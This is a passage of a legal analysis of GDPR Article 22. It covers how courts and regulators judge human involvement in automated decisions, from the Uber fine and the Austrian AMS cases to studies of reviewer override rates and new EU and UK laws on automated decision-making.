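In December 2025, Kellner and Legath reported in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* that a court had referred to the CJEU another case on automated credit scoring and Article 22.

### The fine for Uber's automatic deactivations

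In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, mainly for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. Toby Sterling of Reuters, who saw the decision, called the fine the second-largest yet under the GDPR (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The case began in 2020, when a human rights organisation submitted a complaint by more than 170 French drivers to the French data protection authority, CNIL. The Dutch authority took the lead because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

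The Dutch data protection authority's decision against Uber concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers flagged for suspected fraud, for example because a driver seemed to have taken a detour to raise the fare. Drivers with low customer ratings could lose their accounts temporarily or permanently. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The deactivations affected drivers significantly because they could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* states that Uber also failed to inform drivers sufficiently about automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations.

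Uber has appealed the decision, and no court has yet given a final ruling. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute suspensions. It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

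On the authority's findings, the competence test and the contribution test give the same result in this case. If software suspended a driver before anyone at Uber saw the driver's case, no one could have stopped the suspension and no one's assessment contributed to it. A review of the driver's complaint the next day would come too late to change this. One could still argue that a short suspension had no significant effect, though a driver who suddenly loses an income may disagree.

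The permanent deactivations could become a harder case on appeal. Uber and the authority disagree about whether a person took part in them at all. If Uber proves that employees approved each one, the court will have to decide what kind of approval is enough. Uber might then point to the employees' authority and instructions, as it did in Amsterdam in 2023. In that case it had the protocols but could not explain the employees' influence on three of the four decisions. The 2023 case differs from the one behind the fine, because its drivers lost their accounts for alleged fraud after two employees had handled their cases.

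In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a collective action, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber's software breaches Article 22 because, without human involvement, it sets drivers' pay for each ride and decides which drivers are offered it.

### The pattern across the cases

The table compares the people involved, what they could do, what the evidence showed about their conduct, and what the court or authority asked.

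| Case | Person and powers | What the person did | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, three Uber drivers | Two risk-team employees who could confirm or rule out fraud | Uber did not show how they influenced the result | What did the employees contribute? |
| Amsterdam, fourth Uber driver | The risk team, with the same protocols | A personal interview took place before deactivation | Did a person really intervene? |
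| Austria, 2020 | Counsellors with the final say | The court left this open | Who makes the final decision? |
| Austria, 2023 | The same counsellors | The lower court had made no detailed findings | Did the algorithm play the determining role? |
| Austria, 2025 | The same counsellors, with a duty to depart from wrong results | Interviews came first; compulsory use never began | Was their part substantive or only formal? |
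| Bayreuth, 2025 | The agency's paying customer, who formally decides | The court presumed that the score was decisive | How strongly did the score influence the customer? |
| KSV1870 | Nobody at the energy supplier before the refusal | Nothing before the refusal | Was the score decisive? |
| Hamburg, 2025 | Nobody before the refusal | Nothing before the refusal | Did the company explain its automated refusals? |
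| Uber fine, 2026 | Nobody before deactivation, on the authority's findings | Nothing before deactivation | Did any person take part? |

The KSV1870 and Hamburg decisions and the Uber fine involved no human reviewer, so strict and lenient authorities would have reached the same conclusion about human involvement. These cases therefore give little help in choosing between the competence and contribution tests.

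The choice of test mattered where reviewers had real powers. The Amsterdam court and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court both refused to treat those powers as sufficient, but for different reasons. In Amsterdam, Uber had not explained what influence its employees had. In Vienna, the algorithm might have determined the result even if the counsellors had some influence. The Austrian ruling of 2020 supports the opposite view, but the Supreme Administrative Court set it aside. The Federal Administrative Court's 2025 ruling is the strongest recent support for controllers who rely on well-designed powers, because the court accepted them without proof of how counsellors had decided individual cases. However, it relied on interviews, a duty to depart from wrong results and checks for routine acceptance, which is much more than a formal power to override.

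The results also depended on which party a lack of evidence counted against. The Amsterdam court held Uber's failure to explain its employees' work against Uber, and the court in Bayreuth presumed that a paying customer had followed the score. In the 2025 Austrian case, the lack of any sign that counsellors would rubber-stamp results counted in favour of AMS. A reasonable explanation is that Uber had already made its decisions and should have been able to say what its employees did, while AMS could describe only how counsellors were supposed to work. If AMAS had gone into regular use, AMS would have found it harder to rely on its guidelines alone, because its monitoring would have recorded how often counsellors departed from the results.

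None of these cases involved a reviewer who demonstrably read every file and always agreed with the software, or a clerk whose rating fed into a model she could not overrule. Recruitment may soon bring more cases about reviewers with real power to overrule the software, since the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment for its 2027 joint enforcement action. Most employers with a hiring manager will be able to name someone who had that power, so the national authorities will learn more by asking what the manager did with the applications she rejected.

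## Measuring what human reviewers contribute

An employer or a court needs some way to measure what a hiring manager did with the applications she rejected. An employer can count how often reviewers change the machine's outputs (the override rate) and how long they spend on each file. It can also show reviewers the same file with different machine scores, or plant errors and see how many they catch. The override rate is the easiest of these figures to collect, but it is not very informative without the others.

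### Four measures and what they miss

The override rate depends on how often the machine is wrong and how carefully people check it, so a low rate can mean good software or careless reviewers. The rate also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses loan scenarios in which a model flags its own uncertain predictions for a human lender. In the scenario it considers most troubling, the model predicts a low risk and the lender refuses the loan anyway. If lenders do this more often to members of a protected group, their overrides add discrimination that the model alone would not have produced. A bank should therefore report separately how often its reviewers turn refusals into approvals and approvals into refusals.

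Time per file is most useful for showing that no assessment took place, as with the Austrian energy supplier's refusal within one minute. A long time proves much less, because a reviewer may have a file open while answering emails. Averages can also hide neglect. If a hiring manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and five seconds on each of 80 red ones, her average is about two minutes per candidate, although she has hardly looked at most of them.

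The shift in decisions shows how much the software's recommendation influences reviewers. Suppose 80% of reviewers refuse an applicant when the software recommends refusal, and 30% refuse the same applicant when it recommends approval. The shift is 50 percentage points. If no reviewer deliberately does the opposite of what the software recommends, half of them follow its recommendation on this applicant, and the other half would each decide the same way whatever it recommended. This measure comes closest to the contribution test, under which it matters whether a reviewer would still have refused if the software had recommended approval.

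A small shift does not prove that anyone assessed the applicant, because a reviewer who refuses everyone without reading their files has a shift of zero. A large shift isn't always a fault, since a careful reviewer would take a reliable score into account. The bank also has to run the test on old or fictional files, so that no real applicant receives a decision influenced by a false score.

The bank can test whether reviewers notice the machine's errors by planting files with a known wrong output in their queue and counting how many they correct. This requires knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions it is difficult or impossible to identify the unbiased outcome, which also makes automation bias hard to prove. A bank can easily plant an output that counts a debt the applicant has already repaid, but an employer would struggle to plant a wrong judgment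 about which of two good candidates would be the better colleague. Reviewers may also work more carefully when they expect a test, and a reviewer who reverses every output will catch every planted error.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

In this invented example, a bank's software recommends refusing 300 applications. Anna and Ben both have full authority to approve any of these applications. Each reviews all 300 and reverses 3, an override rate of 1%. The bank has also added to their queues 50 files in which it knows the refusal is wrong. Anna catches 45 of these and Ben catches 4.

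| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to reverse a refusal | Full | Full |
| Reversals among the 300 real files | 3 (1%) | 3 (1%) |
| Planted wrong refusals caught, out of 50 | 45 (90%) | 4 (8%) |
| Override rate with the planted files included | 48 of 350 (13.7%) | 7 of 350 (2%) |

The difference is too large to be due to chance. With only 50 planted files, the catch rates are uncertain, but the 95% confidence intervals run from about 78% to 97% for Anna and from 2% to 19% for Ben. Anna also reversed only 1% of the real refusals, so she does not catch errors simply by reversing many refusals.

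Ben's three reversals also look doubtful. If Anna's three were correct and she catches real errors as reliably as planted ones, the 300 real files probably contained three or four wrong refusals. At a catch rate of 8%, Ben would most likely have found none of them, so some of his reversals were probably mistakes. Nobody would notice this if the bank reported only the override rate.

The competence test treats Anna and Ben alike if they have the same training, time and authority. Under the contribution test, most of the 297 refusals that Anna upheld probably count as human decisions, because she would have reversed them if she had found something wrong. Ben let through 46 of the 50 errors, so an applicant he refused has good reason to doubt that anyone assessed the application.

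### The problem of software that outperforms people

In their 2018 paper on human-computer interaction (HCI), *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, Veale, Binns and Van Kleek raised a difficulty for any test that requires meaningful human input. They argued that if an organisation has good reason to expect a system to outperform people, routine disagreement with it would be "at best arbitrary and at worst, harmful". They concluded that such systems must always count as solely automated. On this view, reviewers can contribute less as the software improves, however much authority they have.

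*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, adds that reviewers find the remaining errors hard to detect because organisations use AI systems only if they are very good at their task. This difficulty is serious for systems that are that good, but many are not. Green's review, discussed below, describes high error rates in algorithms that governments use in welfare, policing and education.

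Software that is better on average can still make errors that a person can recognise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software makes 10 wrong decisions in 1,000 files and a reviewer working alone would make 100. She reviews the software's decisions and changes 12 of them. If 8 of her changes are right and 4 are wrong, the number of errors falls from 10 to 6. If only 5 are right, it rises to 12. For yes-or-no decisions in which both kinds of error are equally bad, a reviewer improves the results if more than half of her changes are right, even if she is less accurate than the software overall.

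*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a study in which a subset of judges outperformed algorithmic recommendations. The researchers collected further facts from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and the recommendation of a pretrial officer. A model trained with these facts predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately but did worse at predicting those of the judges who underperformed. This suggests that the better judges used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, though it does not prove what any of them was thinking.

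Veale and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest when the reviewer sees only what the software sees. They took the problem as a reason to build systems in which people can add to the machine's results. They also pointed out that human intervention after the decision needs meaningful input too, though by then the data subject can bring new facts.

The argument also fails to distinguish a person's contribution to one case from her contribution to the whole system. An analyst who checks the bank's software every month and corrects its weights may prevent hundreds of wrong refusals without ever assessing an applicant, so she contributes only to the system. A careful reviewer who always agrees with the software contributes only to individual decisions, which is the kind of contribution that counts under Article 22.

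Anna caught 90% of the planted errors, so she probably contributed to any given refusal. But she missed five, and she may have skimmed the file for that refusal too. A bank can reduce this uncertainty by planting errors at different times of day and in different kinds of application.

### What researchers knew by 2022

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) compared what policies expect of reviewers with research on what reviewers do. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Twenty of the 41 documents restricted solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggested people could not reliably perform the oversight these policies relied on.

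Automation bias can lead people to make omission errors, where they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, where they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. In a London trial of live facial recognition, police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were, even though they were not obliged to follow the system.

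American judges, by contrast, regularly departed from algorithms that assessed the risk of releasing defendants before trial, often to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green argued that the power to override was already common in such settings and that most of the evidence suggested it did not improve outcomes.

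Under Article 22, the London officers may have added too little to the machine's matches to pass the contribution test. The judges added a lot, and many of their decisions would pass, although the results were often worse. Green's review is therefore good evidence that authority does not guarantee better decisions, but weaker evidence that people with authority contribute nothing. He also mentioned an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who used a child-protection algorithm overrode many of its errors.

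Other studies also found that people do not simply copy algorithms. According to *Man and machine*, participants in a 2019 experiment changed their predictions in only 7% of cases when they saw algorithmic advice. In another experiment that year, people with advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm. In a trial with real judges, those who received a pretrial risk tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time.

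Reviewers' habits can also change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. An override rate measured in a system's first months may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in its third year.

Green's proposal still allows for human judgment. Agencies would justify in writing why they want to use an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review and approve this justification before the agency starts. A bank that tests its reviewers with planted errors before launch would produce this kind of evidence.

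### Experiments with hiring and lending decisions

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) is one of the later experiments on how recommendations affect reviewers. Its usable data came from 528 members of the public in the United States and covered 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five job candidates' CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and other people had rated these four candidates' work histories as similarly good. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified.

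Each participant first chose among candidates without AI, then made three more choices with simulated AI recommendations. The recommendations were balanced in some scenarios and favoured one racial group moderately or completely in others. Because the candidates' qualifications stayed comparable while the recommendations changed, the design tests how decisions shift with the recommendations.

Without AI, participants selected mostly white candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only candidates from the other group. When the AI was moderately biased, participants favored a group at a rate that did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even participants who said the recommendations were poor followed them to some extent.

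Participants had full authority to choose any candidate, so the experiment shows that authority alone does not protect a decision from a biased recommendation. But the task made it unusually easy to follow the AI. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the recommendation to choose between them without ignoring any evidence about their qualifications. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment does not show whether people would have accepted a clear mistake.

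Some participants were still inattentive. Wilson and colleagues removed 345 of 2,300 trials (15%) because people had chosen the unqualified candidate. Random choice would have produced 60%, so most participants read the CVs at least well enough to exclude that person. They could still have let the AI decide between similar candidates. Under the contribution test, a rejection might then rest on the machine's output alone, even though the reviewer had read everything.

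The participants were not professional recruiters, although many had some hiring experience. Wilson and colleagues did not find that this experience, or familiarity with AI in hiring, made a significant difference. This analysis was exploratory, so it is only a weak reason to doubt that more competence would help. The time limit was meant to resemble real recruitment, where screeners may spend about a minute on each CV.

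The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service, found a much weaker influence among professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan each time. 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

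The applicants were real participants from an earlier stage of the experiment, in which they had added up numbers or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well. Professionals with the generic AI also learned that it considered gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI grades clearly differed, the professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and Gaudeul and colleagues described this behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms.

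Even this small influence affected who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The EU Policy Lab (2025) later stressed these effects and warned that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. A recommendation can have little influence on most individual choices and still change the overall result for a group.

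Most of these professionals would probably pass the contribution test, because their choices depended largely on their own views. Yet they would usually have earned more by following the AI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because Gaudeul and colleagues trained the models on data from the same group of applicants, without a separate test set, and the AI might have performed less well with new people. The experiment still shows that a real contribution can consist partly of a reviewer's prejudice, as when Germans preferred Germans and Italians preferred Italians.

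In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. If an employer gives reviewers the power to override without saying what it is for, their overrides may have little to do with the AI's mistakes.

Explaining an algorithm does not always help people recognise its mistakes. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had practised for several rounds. This is a problem for a competence test that treats training on the system as enough.

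Data from a working recruitment platform are more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares shortlists that recruiters made by searching a CV database, shortlists that an AI produced by matching candidates to jobs, and shortlists that combined the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer to both genders than the AI's, and more deliberation by recruiters led to fairer results. This gives some support to measuring how long reviewers take, though recruiters who take longer may differ in other ways from those who decide quickly.

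### A field trial in which reviewers improved the results

The best evidence that people with authority can contribute comes from child protection in a US county, where the GDPR does not apply. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers had to decide within minutes which families to investigate. For a random subset of the reports, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years.

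The workers kept full autonomy and did not have to look at the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the tool. The overall rate of investigations stayed the same, and the teams did not investigate children with high scores more often. They investigated more children who were later found to have suffered harm, and fewer who were in better health.

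Grimon and Mills also analysed the notes teams wrote during their discussions. Teams with the tool seemed to pay more attention to information that complemented the score, such as the family's structure and recent changes in its circumstances. The algorithm summarised the family's history, which left workers more time to consider the new allegation. Workers could also ask whether an investigation would help the child, whereas the algorithm predicted only the risk of removal.

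This answers part of the outperformance problem, because the software and the workers were not doing exactly the same task. A system may predict removals better than any social worker without being better at deciding which families to visit. The same could apply at a bank when an employee knows that an applicant is about to start a better-paid job, though many loan reviewers have no such information.

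The trial randomly varied access to the algorithm, not access to human reviewers, so it shows directly that the tool helped the workers. Grimon and Mills had to estimate how the algorithm would have performed alone, because they could not legally or practically leave decisions about children to software. They found that workers with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. This is fairly good evidence that humans contributed across the system, but it does not establish that every team assessed every report carefully.

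### Override rates from public systems

One of the best-known override rates comes from Spain's VioGén system. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form and the software assigns one of five risk levels. Her police protection depends on that level. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, an override rate of 5%.

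Eticas took the 95% figure from a study published in 2014, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also dates it to that year. The police introduced a new version of the form in March 2019, and The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025. The figure is therefore not good evidence of how officers work today. Eticas also refers in one passage to 95% of officers instead of 95% of cases, which is a very different claim.

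Officers could raise the score but not lower it. An officer who thought a score was too high had to keep it, and her forced agreement still counted towards the 95%. That figure combines these cases with those in which she thought the score was too low and could raise it, although only the latter show anything about how she used her power.

Eticas concluded that officers were delegating their agency to the system. That may be right, but the override rate does not prove it. A 5% override rate would be good if the software underestimated the danger to about one woman in twenty and officers found most of these cases, but alarming if it underestimated the danger to one in five. Data on later assaults against women whose low scores officers left unchanged would be much more useful. Eticas also cites a report that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload,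 which would be hard to explain if they agreed with the scores only because the scores were right.

Martínez Cristóbal studied VioGén and RisCanvi, the risk assessment tool used in Catalonia's prisons. He offers another explanation, arguing that professionals set aside their own judgment because of automation bias and because public administration pressures them to be cautious. Officers may be blamed if they depart from the score and something goes wrong, but can cite the system's assessment if they followed it. His study draws on laws, technical evaluations and official documents, so it can explain why officers might defer but does not measure how often they do.

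An override rate for RisCanvi would be even harder to interpret. El País (2021) reported that about 800 psychologists, lawyers, social workers and other professionals used the tool. Their assessments of prisoners, for example of impulsiveness or emotional instability, go into the algorithm together with data such as sentence length and disciplinary sanctions. A psychologist who agrees with the result may partly be agreeing with herself. Like the clerk whose rating goes into the bank's model, she contributes to the score, but she may also have a say afterwards. The override rate would not include her earlier contribution.

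Override rates are also hard to interpret when reviewers face pressure not to override, as in Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people. A low rate there could mean that advisers agreed with the algorithm, did not check it, or found mistakes and kept quiet. To tell these apart, the employment service would have had to ask advisers to record disagreement separately from formal overrides.

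### What UK employers could show the regulator

On 31 March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance and its findings about hiring managers who neglect low-scoring candidates (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026). The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* reports that more than 30 employers spoke to the ICO voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions.

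Most of these employers thought they were using software only to support human decisions. But they could not consistently show the ICO how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. In some cases, no manager intervened in the rejection of low-scoring candidates.

By contrast, the ICO counts it as meaningful human involvement when a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, considers other material such as CVs, and then decides whom to reject. Employers must either review every candidate in this way or apply the safeguards for automated decisions.

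The findings are useful because they concern real employers rather than a simulated task, but we can't tell from them how common the problem is. The ICO stresses that it did not carry out an audit or investigation, and it gives no override or catch rates. Employers who volunteer to speak to a regulator may also be more careful than others, so practice elsewhere could be worse.

An employer could check its own managers fairly easily by comparing how long they keep the files of high-scoring and low-scoring candidates open, and then giving a few strong fictional applicants low scores. If managers spend only seconds on low-scoring candidates and miss nearly all the strong fictional applicants, their authority to reconsider a rejection has little practical value.

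### Whether authority leads to contribution

The reviewers in these studies had similar freedom to depart from the machine, but they used it very differently.

| Source | Reviewers and their authority | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Members of the public, free to choose any candidate | Largely followed the AI when choosing between similar candidates |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals, free to choose either applicant | Mostly relied on their own preferences |
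| Grimon and Mills | Social workers with full autonomy | Combined the score with other information and improved the results |
| Eticas | Police officers who could raise a score but not lower it | Kept 95% of scores, according to a 2014 study |
| ICO | Hiring managers who could select any candidate | Often neglected candidates with low scores |

The authority to override is clearly not enough to ensure that reviewers contribute. How much it helps is much less clear, because none of these researchers gave only some reviewers that authority. Their studies also differ in the reviewers' information, time and incentives. For example, Grimon and Mills' social workers worked in teams and knew things the algorithm did not, and either fact could explain why they did better than Wilson and colleagues' participants.

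Employers can make it easier for reviewers to use their authority to override the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and that overriding the system not harm the careers of reviewers who have targets for how many cases to process.

A bank could test the effect of authority to reverse refusals by giving all its reviewers the same training and the same files with planted errors. A randomly chosen half could reverse refusals themselves, while the others would need a manager's permission. All reviewers would privately record each refusal they thought was wrong. If those who needed permission noticed just as many errors but reversed fewer, the lack of authority would have stopped them from acting on their assessments. If they also noticed fewer errors, they had probably stopped looking because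 they did not expect to be able to change anything.

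## Laws that restate or drop the word "solely"

Legislators have written new rules for the same kind of decision while courts have been working out how much a reviewer must do. Three EU laws adopted since 2023 give people rights even when software played only a part in a decision, so a company cannot avoid those rights by showing that an employee was involved. The United Kingdom kept the word "solely" and defined it. The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, and negotiations continue.

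### The AI Act: material influence and a right to an explanation

The AI Act lists uses that normally make an AI system high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment and assessing benefit claims. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under Recital 53, a system that does not materially influence the outcome is one that has no impact on the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision.

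Like the "determining role" in the SCHUFA judgment, this wording concerns the weight of the machine's output, but it sets a much lower threshold. Suppose a bank employee studies every application and treats the software's score as one factor among five. She passes the contribution test, but the score still materially influences her decisions. A conscientious reviewer can therefore remove a decision from the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR while the software stays in the high-risk class.

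The exemption also requires the system to do one of four limited things, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for an assessment. The tool in Davis and Schwemer's example, which finds similar past cases for a welfare official, might qualify as preparatory. The system may also look for deviations from earlier decisions, for example by checking whether a teacher's grades depart from her usual pattern. The teacher has to grade first, and the system must not replace or influence her assessment "without proper human review", a term the AI Act does not define.

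Before putting a system on the market, its provider decides whether the exemption applies, based on what the system is intended to do. An official who always copies the result of the most similar past case would give the search tool far more influence than its provider intended. Like a competence test based on documents, the exemption can therefore overlook what people do once the system is in use.

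None of this helps the bank that refused the man's loan, because its software profiles loan applicants and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

He gains more from Article 86. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of listed high-risk system, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights. He can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so the employee's click does not defeat his claim. The explanation could also help him under the GDPR, because an honest account of the software's role would have to include what the employee did.

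Article 86 gives him no right to a new review, and it applies only if other EU law does not provide the explanation. It may also not help him when two companies share the work, because the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority. An energy supplier that only receives a number from a credit agency could argue that the agency is the deployer and that the supplier merely bought information. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the SCHUFA judgment, but it was interpreting the GDPR, not the AI Act.

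The right in Article 86 will probably have little practical effect for another year. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved amendments to the AI Act (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to August 2028. The right depends on the same high-risk classification as those duties.

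### Platform workers: a human being must decide

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers people who work through digital platforms such as Uber, including the self-employed. Member states had to turn it into national law by 2 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

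Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker equally, "shall be taken by a human being". This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR in two ways. A platform cannot rely on contract or consent to let software decide, and the worker does not have to prove that a suspension had a significant effect. Even the brief suspensions that Uber defended in its dispute with the Dutch data protection authority would need a human decision.

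The directive does not define what it means for a human being to take a decision. A platform that wants to stop suspected fraud overnight could pay an employee to confirm each suspension. Formally, she would be taking the decisions. If she never looked at the cases, a court would probably reject the arrangement because her confirmation would add no protection. But the court would need something like the contribution test to justify that conclusion.

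The directive describes the abilities people need in more detail for oversight of the system as a whole. Platforms must evaluate the effects of automated systems on workers at least every two years. The people in charge of this must have the necessary "competence, training and authority", including the power to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that power. This competence test is close to the AI Act's rules for overseers and comes with the protection against reprisals that Poland's employment advisers lacked. But it does not expressly apply to the employee who suspends a driver.

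Article 11 makes it harder for a platform to hide that a person approved a decision without considering it. Workers can demand an explanation of any decision "taken or supported" by an automated decision-making system and discuss it with a contact person who has the competence and authority to clarify the reasons. For a suspension, termination or refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to answer in writing.

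Under the directive, all four drivers in the Amsterdam dispute could have demanded reasons, including the one Uber had interviewed, because the software at least supported every decision. The drivers in the WIE International case would gain less, because software may still set their pay and allocate rides by itself, though they can ask for an explanation and a review.

### Borrowers: a review whenever software was involved

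The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) comes closest to the man's case. Member states had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) applies where a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Nearly every modern lender's assessments meet that condition, even when employees read the files carefully.

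The consumer can then demand human intervention from the lender. The directive breaks this down into three rights:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- a chance to express his point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer about the automated processing and about his right to a human assessment.

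This settles most of the uncertainty that the word "solely" created for the man at the bank. He does not have to show that the employee's click was a formality, and the bank cannot remove his protection by involving her. His protection does not depend on how much a person did before the refusal, so the directive does not use the competence test or the contribution test to decide who is protected.

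The same problem arises at the review, because the directive does not state what authority the second employee must have or how thoroughly she must examine the application. She might open the file, see the same recommendation and confirm it again without assessing the man's application herself. The Article 29 Working Party's guidance on human intervention under the GDPR calls for a thorough assessment by someone able to change the decision. That would be a sensible standard here too, but the directive does not refer to it.

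The directive also excludes mortgages and, in general, loans of more than 100,000 euros. Its definition of credit leaves out continuing services that customers pay for in instalments as they receive them. The directive would therefore not cover CK's phone contract at 10 euros a month or the Austrian customer's electricity supply, even though the companies refused both customers because of their credit scores.

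### The UK defines "solely"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording comes from *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. A court or controller judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, "among other things", how far profiling produced the decision.

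The phrase "in the taking of the decision" fits the contribution test better than the competence test, because a person who could have taken part but did not was hardly involved in taking the decision. The word "meaningful" could also require competence, since a court could easily find the involvement of an untrained clerk who guesses at random meaningless. The definition is therefore compatible with the cumulative test but does not clearly adopt it.

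The sentence about profiling makes the machine's share of the decision relevant, as the CJEU did in the SCHUFA judgment, but the UK Parliament set no threshold for how large a share is too large. The sentence could mislead a court when an expert reads every file and agrees with the software each time. Her decisions match the recommendations that profiling produced, but they also rest on her own assessment. The words "among other things" allow the court to take that assessment into account.

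Ministers may also make regulations specifying cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. These regulations could give controllers certainty that the contribution test does not provide. A government could also use them to declare a brief check sufficient for a whole category of decisions.

The UK places lighter restrictions on decisions that meet its definition. Controllers there may make most solely automated decisions on an ordinary legal basis, without one of the EU's exceptions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data. They must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. An employer whose hiring managers ignore low-scoring candidates, as the ICO found in some cases, could therefore keep its process and add these safeguards. A strict reading of "meaningful" thus burdens controllers less than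 a strict reading of "solely" does in the EU.

### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, separate from the amendments to the AI Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as COM(2025) 837, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording for Article 22. (The Council represents the governments of the member states, and the country holding its presidency drafts the compromises.)

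The Commission wanted to replace the right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with a rule that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where contract, law or explicit consent covers it. Its version also widened the contract exception by allowing a solely automated decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

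EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Logically there is little difference, since a rule that allows something only in three cases forbids it in all others. The new wording could still matter, because courts usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might interpret the conditions of a permission more broadly.

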